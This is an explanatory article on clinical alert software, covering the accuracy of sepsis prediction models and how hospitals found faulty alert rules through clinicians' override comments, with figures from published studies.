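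Such a judgement should be enough to change the order. Wrongly withholding fluid and wrongly giving it can both kill, so under the threshold formula used earlier for mammogram exemptions, the required certainty would be much closer to 50 percent than to 98 percent. Waiting for better proof would also have been risky, because her blood pressure was already dangerously low.

The guideline does not require better proof either. Under it, clinicians should consider the individual patient when choosing the initial volume and reassess often, because too much or too little fluid can do harm. A doctor who gives a dialysis patient less fluid for a stated reason is following the guideline and overriding only a protocol that left out that advice. It is fair to require a written reason, since the measure would otherwise excuse doctors who gave too little out of habit, but it would be unfair to require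 a trial in dialysis patients.

Unlike a mammogram, fluid can also be given in portions. CMS allows this, so a doctor can order 250 mL, check the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and then decide whether to give more. The patient's response to each portion is evidence that no trial could supply, and a doctor needs much less certainty to order 250 mL than to order or refuse 1,800 mL.

### How well sepsis alerts predict

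Epic, the record software company, sells a widely used sepsis model that repeatedly scores patients from the data in their charts. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18 percent of stays but caught only 33 percent of the sepsis cases.

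For every 1,000 stays, those results mean:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 159 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 775 |

About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, so a nurse who doubted an alert would usually have been right. The system also failed to flag two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

Later work at the same university suggested that even this may have overstated the model's accuracy. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues counted only the scores that the Epic model produced before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. By that measure, the model was about as accurate as a coin toss. Its apparent accuracy had come partly from charts in which the doctors' actions already showed that they suspected sepsis, by which point even a correct alert can be useless.

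These results are for the first version of Epic's model. Scientific American reports that Epic has released a second version, which the company says performs better, and that Epic cites studies in which its model improved patients' outcomes. A hospital can test such claims by running the model on its own patients before showing anyone an alert.

Other systems also produce false alarms. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente says it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

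The figure of half is one nurse's guess, and it covers more than sepsis alerts. It would also be a good result for such a dangerous disease if a false alarm led only to a two-minute examination. The number of false alarms a hospital can tolerate depends on what staff must do after each alert. A model whose alerts are wrong seven times in eight might be acceptable as a prompt to examine the patient, but it is a poor reason to start nearly two litres of fluid before anyone has done so.

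### A score with no condition to dispute

A doctor who disputes the mammogram reminder can point to the exact condition that fails. A model trained on past patients combines many measurements into one number, and no single condition decides the result.

In an invented and much simplified score, the software gives 3 points for low blood pressure, 1 for a fast pulse, 1 for age over 75 and 2 for high creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. It alerts at 6 points. A dialysis patient over 75 with low blood pressure and a fast pulse scores 7. Her creatinine is always high, so those 2 points aren't evidence of infection, and without them she would score 5 and trigger no alert. A nurse who could see the points for each item could explain this to a charge nurse following a protocol, but a nurse who sees only the total can say only that it seems wrong, which is a weak argument.

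SEP-1 allows that kind of correction for its own definition of sepsis. The definition is long and fussy, but staff can find the criterion they disagree with. A clinician can document that an abnormal result is normal for the patient because of a chronic condition, and the result then generally stops counting as a sign of sepsis. Under CMS's rules, it still counts if the same note also attributes it to an acute illness or an infection.

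A real model may use dozens of inputs, and the weight of one may depend on the others. Some software lists the inputs that raised the score most. This helps, but the list does not give the conditions for an alert, and a clinician who finds that one input is misleading still cannot tell from the list what the score would have been without it. Suchi Saria, who develops sepsis software at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that tools need to identify the specific signals behind an alert. She compares a model to a new team member, whose help colleagues will not use if they cannot understand it.

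Nurses at UC Davis Health in California had a similar problem with BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked pulse, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, one of the nurses, said that the alerts reported changes without specifics and that she often followed them up and found nothing. The hospital stopped using the device after a pilot of about a year because the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Beebe said nurses were noticing the sickest patients before the device flagged them.

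Even a fully explained score leaves out whatever is not in the record. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, cites how patients walk and how they answer questions. The catheter below the woman's collarbone may also have been missing from the record. If she had never been to St. Rose before, the software might have had no data showing that she was on dialysis.

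### What US regulators expect clinicians to be able to check

A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it applies the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026.

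The FDA expects developers to meet this condition by describing in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they built it on and how well it performed in testing. Clinicians should also be able to see the patient information behind each recommendation. The 2026 revision is more lenient than the previous edition towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but it keeps the independent review condition.

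The mammogram reminder passes that test easily, but a sepsis score that shows only a number does not. An explanation would be of little use to a nurse with a collapsing patient if it took five minutes to read. The 2022 edition listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a medical device, and warned that people under time pressure are more likely to accept what a computer suggests.

The guidance also concerns what the software makes possible, but being able to review the reasons for a flag makes no difference if hospital policy requires staff to start fluids whenever it appears. Halamka and Cerrato, who both work for Mayo Clinic Platform, describe a policy that addresses this problem. Mayo Clinic does not allow staff to use complex AI tools in urgent or critical situations unless a qualified clinician reviews the output and makes the decision. They also take Hart's story as evidence that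 AI cannot match clinical experience, but the story does not establish this, since nobody has shown that the alert was wrong.

### The case for early alerts

Sepsis affects about 49 million people a year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), and it can kill within hours. The charge nurse in Hart's story was right to want the woman seen at once. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State, which requires hospitals to follow sepsis protocols. Each extra hour staff took to draw blood cultures, measure lactate and give antibiotics was associated with 4 percent higher odds of death.

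The study found no such link for the time taken to finish the fluid. Because it was observational, it does not prove that faster treatment saved lives or that giving fluid slowly is harmless. But it suggests that a hospital could insist on fast antibiotics, which are seldom dangerous for a dialysis patient, and leave clinicians more room to question the fluid.

Some prediction models have had better results than Epic's first version. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined a system called TREWS at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians may confirm the clearest cases fastest,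 so the alert may not explain the whole difference. At two emergency departments in San Diego, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) reported that the death rate from sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower after another model, COMPOSER, came into use. Other changes in care over the same period could have contributed.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of a much simpler alert. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched on alerts in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals at different times, in random order. The trial included about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, patients in wards with active alerts were 15 percent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7 to 23 percent).

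That alert used qSOFA, which counts three signs: low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion. The 2026 guidelines recommend other screening scores over qSOFA, so a hospital might get even better results with one of those. A nurse who gets a qSOFA alert can check all three signs at the bedside in a minute and tell a colleague which one is wrong.

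## Faulty rules discovered through clinicians' angry comments

When clinicians at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, overrode an alert, they could type a comment, and they often explained exactly what was wrong with the alert. The software kept the comments for audit but didn't send them to anyone. Dinesh Banjara, a student researcher who was reviewing overrides, happened to notice that some of the comments were furious, including one that read "you are stupid".

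Staff checked a few of the rules behind these comments and found that some were broken. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then examined every rule that had drawn at least ten comments (*Cranky comments*, 2018).

### How many rules were faulty

Between 30 May 2015 and 20 March 2017, 282 rules at Partners displayed at least one alert. Clinicians left ten or more comments on 120 of them, for a total of 36,369 comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the findings.

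The reviewers called a rule broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic. If the rule worked as written but did not account for an important fact in a patient's chart, they said it could be improved. They found 62 broken rules and 13 that could be improved, leaving 45 with no fault. The 75 faulty rules made up 62.5 percent of those examined and 26.6 percent of all 282 rules.

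A rule counted as "broken" if it produced even one wrong alert, so these figures do not show how often the rules misfired. The reviewers also did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those were probably faulty too.

### Three faulty rules

One rule concerned patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. It was meant to warn clinicians if a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or if nobody had measured it in the past 90 days. Doctors complained that the alert appeared for patients with normal results. This happened because the rule could not interpret the word "hemolyzed", which the laboratory may enter instead of a number. It means that red blood cells in the sample burst and released potassium, which spoils the measurement.

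After the repair, the number of alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Some of the 503 lost alerts may have been useful. Aaron and colleagues write that the repaired rule requires a numeric result below 3.0. If that is the only condition, the rule no longer warns about patients who have no recent test, or whose only sample was spoiled and who need another.

The second rule was meant to recommend a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. But it appeared for patients on carvedilol, which is a beta-blocker, and one clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol also blocks a second kind of receptor, and the drug list allowed each drug only one class, so it was filed under "alpha/beta blockers", a class the rule did not check.

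Following this kind of alert can injure a patient. *Smashing the strict hierarchy* (Wright, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient who started carvedilol, a beta-blocker, in hospital after a heart attack. At discharge, an alert wrongly recommended adding a beta-blocker. The resident accepted the recommendation and prescribed atenolol, so the patient went home on two beta-blockers, then returned to the emergency department with a slow heartbeat and low blood pressure. Because the resident had accepted the alert, a hospital that judged its alerts by the override rate would have counted this one as a success.

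The same gap appeared later in an alert for patients about to have heart bypass surgery. As Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) report in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, one clinician's comment led staff to discover that carvedilol was missing from the list of beta-blockers. Adding it cut alerts by 97 percent.

The third rule reminded clinicians to measure blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, in patients taking it. The reminder also appeared for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, which do not require the test, because the rule checked the drug's name but not how the patient took it. Staff excluded the eye drops, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly, perhaps because few had involved eye drops. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues,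 2022) describes nine cases of this type of mistake, including some in which the alert failed to appear when it should have.

In all three rules, as with the mammogram reminder, the software lacked or misread a fact that would have stopped the alert. Adding carvedilol to one list corrects the alert for every patient who takes it, but a missing mastectomy code has to be added to each woman's chart separately. The mammogram rule might not count as broken under Aaron and colleagues' definitions, because it works as specified when the code is absent.

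The comments averaged 25 characters. Clinicians could refute an alert that briefly because they were correcting a fact about the patient, such as whether she had had a mastectomy, rather than disputing the trials behind the rule.

### Ranking the rules by their comments

A hospital with little staff time needs to know which rules to check first. Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules:

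- **Frequency:** the number of comments divided by the number of alerts.
- **Angry wording:** the share of a rule's comments that contained words or punctuation from a list of signs of frustration.
- **A trained classifier:** the share of comments that a simple statistical model judged worth investigating. It learned from a sample of ten comments per rule that a person had labelled.

The table shows how many of the highest-ranked rules were faulty, counting both broken rules and those that could be improved. The last row gives the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one.

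| | Expected by chance | Frequency | Angry wording | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rules in the top 10 | 6.3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Faulty rules in the top 20 | 12.5 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| Faulty rules in the top 30 | 18.8 | 14 | 24 | 26 |
| Faulty ranked above sound | 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.723 | 0.738 |

Ranking by frequency did worse than chance, especially near the top of the list. A random order would put eight or fewer faulty rules in the top 20 only about 2 percent of the time. Over the whole list, however, the ranking's score of 0.487 was close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the safer conclusion is that frequency was uninformative rather than misleading.

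Aaron and colleagues do not explain this result, but the way clinicians use the comment box suggests a reason. Rubins and colleagues found that clinicians typically use it to record clinical context, such as "implant is MRI compatible" in response to an alert about metal implants in patients due for an MRI scan. A rule that works well but has many legitimate exceptions can therefore draw many calm comments, while a broken rule may trigger alerts so often that most clinicians click past them without commenting.

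Suppose a sound rule displays 1,000 alerts and draws 100 comments, 2 of them angry, while a broken rule displays 10,000 alerts and draws 200 comments, 80 of them angry. The sound rule looks worse when measured by comments per alert (10 percent against 2 percent), but the broken rule looks worse when measured by the share of comments that are angry (40 percent against 2 percent).

The classifier did only slightly better than the word list and took much more work, so Partners did not adopt it. The word list may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers refined it by searching comments from the same hospitals. The test also favored both methods, because the reviewers started from the comments when deciding whether a rule was faulty and so could not count faults that nobody had complained about.

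An angry comment does not prove that a rule is faulty. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors had to respond to it as soon as they opened the chart, and one demanded, in capitals, that somebody eliminate an alert that stopped them "FROM STARTING A VISIT". Doctors overrode 59.6 percent of the 1,243 alerts. Yet in the randomised trial of the alert, patients whose doctors received it had a significantly larger fall in blood pressure. The complaint justified moving the alert to later in the visit, but not abolishing it.

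Other comments on that alert do suggest missing data. One doctor wrote "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease). Another wrote "angioedema to ACE!", reporting a reaction to a type of drug the alert could recommend. The designers had set the alert to recommend a different drug for patients with a recorded allergy to that type, so perhaps nobody had entered this patient's reaction in the allergy list.

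### Faults that nobody complains about

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) collects 68 malfunctions from 14 US health care organisations. The researchers interviewed staff at five sites, surveyed specialists, and searched logs of alerts and overrides. The table groups the cases by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design, built wrongly | 14 | A rule for inhaled fluticasone also covers the nasal spray |
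| Faulty design | 11 | A rule meant for all heparins lists only one kind |
| New code missing from the rule | 10 | A new brand of an epilepsy drug triggers no reminder to test its level |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | Importing a rule scrambles its diagnosis codes |
| Error in moving rules between systems | 7 | An untested rule goes live along with a tested set |
| Unexpected kind of value | 6 | Weights change from pounds to kilograms |
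| Other | 10 | A flu vaccination reminder stays off because the person who switches it on is on leave |

The flu reminder stayed off in two separate years. In another case, someone called the help desk because an alert was recommending mammograms for every patient, including men and young children.

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions. Staff found 17 by examining how often alerts appeared, and only 5 by reading override comments. Testing revealed another 5, and the remaining 4 were found in other ways. These counts don't compare the methods fairly, because people recalled most of the cases from memory and only one site supplied comments.

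Clinicians can object only to alerts they see. Alerts appeared wrongly in 33 cases and failed to appear when they should have in 18. One hospital relied on an outside service to judge whether imaging orders were appropriate. When the connection failed for four days, alerts dropped from more than 1,000 a day to none. Nobody complained, but an automated monitor detected the drop.

The mammogram rule could fail in the same way if a programmer excluded every woman with a mastectomy code, including women who still have one breast. A sudden drop in the number of reminders might be the only sign of the error.

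Monitoring the number of alerts can also miss a rule that has been wrong from the start, because the number may never change in a way that attracts attention. More than half of the malfunctions (37 of 68) had existed since the rule first went live. Comments can expose such a rule, provided that it shows people wrong alerts.

### A few alerts cause most of the overrides

A hospital can look for the alerts that clinicians override most instead of starting with comments. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, did this for hospital patients at Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023. They left out alerts about drug interactions and drug allergies.

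Mayo had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode these 11 about 95 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent for the rest. The most frequent alert reminded clinicians to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and clinicians took no action 99 percent of the time. One reason was that it interrupted doctors who opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

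Al Wahsh and colleagues call these alerts malfunctioning, using the word more loosely than Aaron and colleagues do. The alert about home medicines may have worked as programmed and still appeared to the wrong person at the wrong time.

Another alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and this alert came to account for almost 10 percent of overridden alerts. A technical group found no errors in its logic. Bedside nurses at the hospital with the most overrides said checking isolation precautions was outside their role. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

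An alert is harder to retire when a regulation seems to require it, even if the alert seldom changes anyone's care. About half of the interruptions at Mayo were related to regulation or compliance. Nurses took no action on 86 percent of the alerts about planning a patient's discharge, but the expert panel said that the hospital needed those alerts to meet a regulatory standard.

Starting with the most overridden alerts is efficient because repairing fewer than 1 percent of alerts could remove nearly half of the overrides. But it would miss a rare alert with a dangerous fault. The false beta-blocker alert that sent a patient back to hospital would rank low on such a list, especially if doctors accepted it. Al Wahsh and colleagues do not report how far overrides fell after any repair, so their study is better evidence about where overrides come from than about how to reduce them.

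### Reading the comments every day

Mass General Brigham, formerly called Partners, now emails the previous day's comments to the team that maintains its rules, with the angry ones highlighted. Rubins and colleagues describe how this worked there and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville from January 2019 to June 2022. Both institutions also put a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face on their alerts. Clicking a face opens a form whose contents go to the team immediately.

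Clinicians left 623,270 override comments at the two systems but only 2,639 through the faces. A higher proportion of the comments left through the faces were useful complaints, because clinicians knew that the form was for feedback. When a clinician chose a frown without leaving a comment, the team could not tell what had caused it.

The Boston team spends about an hour each working day on the override comments, plus up to half an hour checking charts. There were 393,444 comments over the period, so this is roughly eight seconds per comment, and highlighting the angry ones must therefore matter a good deal. A smaller hospital would have fewer comments but might have no one to investigate them.

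The faces work best for catching sudden mistakes. One of the two systems had an alert for anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a group of antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetic drugs. Somebody changed the rule to show the alert for every adult, to make a screenshot easier, and the change accidentally went live. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the rule within four hours. By then the alert had appeared at 2,042 visits or other encounters. It now appears at about 1.5 encounters a day.

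Clinicians complained that new sepsis alerts were appearing for patients who did not have sepsis, and said they could not see why. The team changed each alert to show the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results that had triggered it. The alerts appeared just as often as before. Clinicians seemed to find them more useful, but nobody measured this.

Another alert told doctors to assign each patient to a "primary team", but a small community hospital in the network did not use such teams, so the alert appeared for all of its patients. After one person complained, the informatics team spoke to the hospital's leaders and turned the alert off there, while other hospitals kept it.

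The comments also included messages intended for someone else. Some doctors typed "please discuss with patient" in the MRI alert, apparently believing, wrongly, that the scanning staff would see it. Others typed their passwords by mistake, so the team built a filter to keep passwords out of the daily email.

### Models that hide alerts

A hospital can also leave a rule as it is and hide the alerts that clinicians are likely to override. At eight Partners hospitals, an alert appeared when a clinician ordered a laboratory test that the patient had recently had. Researchers trained a model on 60,399 of these alerts to predict whether the clinician would cancel the order, and they proposed showing only the alerts that clinicians would probably accept. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar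 system in New York for reducing low-value alerts about shingles vaccination.

Duplicate tests are a sensible place to try this, since hiding a correct alert usually wastes only a blood test. Drug warnings would be riskier, because the model learns from what clinicians do, even when they are wrong. Before its repair, the digoxin rule displayed many false warnings, which clinicians presumably learned to dismiss. A model trained on those dismissals might also hide the warning for a patient whose potassium really was 2.8. It would also treat the false beta-blocker alert as correct because the resident accepted it.

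The error can also perpetuate itself, because clinicians cannot respond to an alert the software hides, so no new data arrive to correct the model. A hospital could reduce the risk by having reviewers judge a sample of past overrides before training the model, still showing a random sample of the alerts it would hide, and never hiding alerts about the most serious dangers.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes treating overrides as signs of what clinicians prefer and using them to train a system that recommends care for patients with long-term conditions such as heart failure. One advantage over hiding pop-ups is that the patient's health over the following weeks or months gives some indication of whether the clinician was right. But a patient can do well after a bad decision, and sicker patients may do badly after a good one.

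Machine learning can instead suggest better exclusions for a person to review. Vanderbilt's medical centre (VUMC) describes work of this kind by Siru Liu, who analysed two years of data to improve alert targeting. A pharmacist can check a suggestion such as "exclude eye drops" more easily than a predicted chance that a clinician will override an alert.

Software can also act without asking the clinician. *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* examined a provincial health system that used both alerts and automatic cancellation to prevent unnecessary blood tests. Cancellation prevented 5.3 percent of the targeted tests and alerts prevented 1.4 percent. This is probably because many community doctors order tests on paper, where no alert can appear, so the difference does not show that cancellation works better when both are possible.

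First Databank, which supplies drug information to pharmacies and hospitals, said in a press release that its new product had cut alerts at a large US pharmacy by 70 percent (FDB (2026)). The product combines related warnings into one message and suppresses some that pharmacists have overridden before. According to the company, pharmacists accepted more than 75 percent of the recommended actions.

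The company's figures are slightly inconsistent. It reports a fall from 241.5 alerts per 250 prescriptions to fewer than 50, a reduction of more than 79 percent. Some of the reduction may also come from how alerts are counted, since three warnings merged into one message count as one alert even if the pharmacist has just as much to read. The press release does not include the number of important warnings the product hid, which a pharmacy would need to know before calling the change safer.

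### Facts that the rule cannot read

None of these repairs would help a rule find a mastectomy that a doctor has mentioned only in a note. In a sample of 200 comments, Rubins and colleagues found that about 12 percent concerned alerts that were wrong because the relevant information was not in structured data. A language model might find some of this information in the notes, since it can interpret ordinary prose. But several of the examples referred to conversations, such as "Verbal with patient", which software can't find in the notes unless someone wrote them down.

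Even an accurate model would make many mistakes when searching for something rare. In the hypothetical group of clinics used earlier, 45 of the 10,000 women had had a double mastectomy that the rule could not detect, and 9,850 women had not had one. Suppose a language model reads all their notes, finds 95 percent of the missing mastectomies, and wrongly reports one for 0.5 percent of the other women. It would then report:

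- 45 × 0.95 ≈ 43 real double mastectomies;
- 9,850 × 0.005 ≈ 49 that never happened.

Of its 92 reports, 43 (47 percent) would be correct. Some errors might come from notes about a patient's mother or about an operation the patient declined. Others might concern women who had lost only one breast.

At 47 percent, the model's output falls far short of the 83 percent certainty calculated earlier for an exemption that staff review every year, but it would still be useful for listing charts to check. Checking all 92 charts at five minutes each would take less than eight hours. Staff could then add the correct code for each woman who had had the operation. If a woman's notes were unclear, they could ask her at her next visit.
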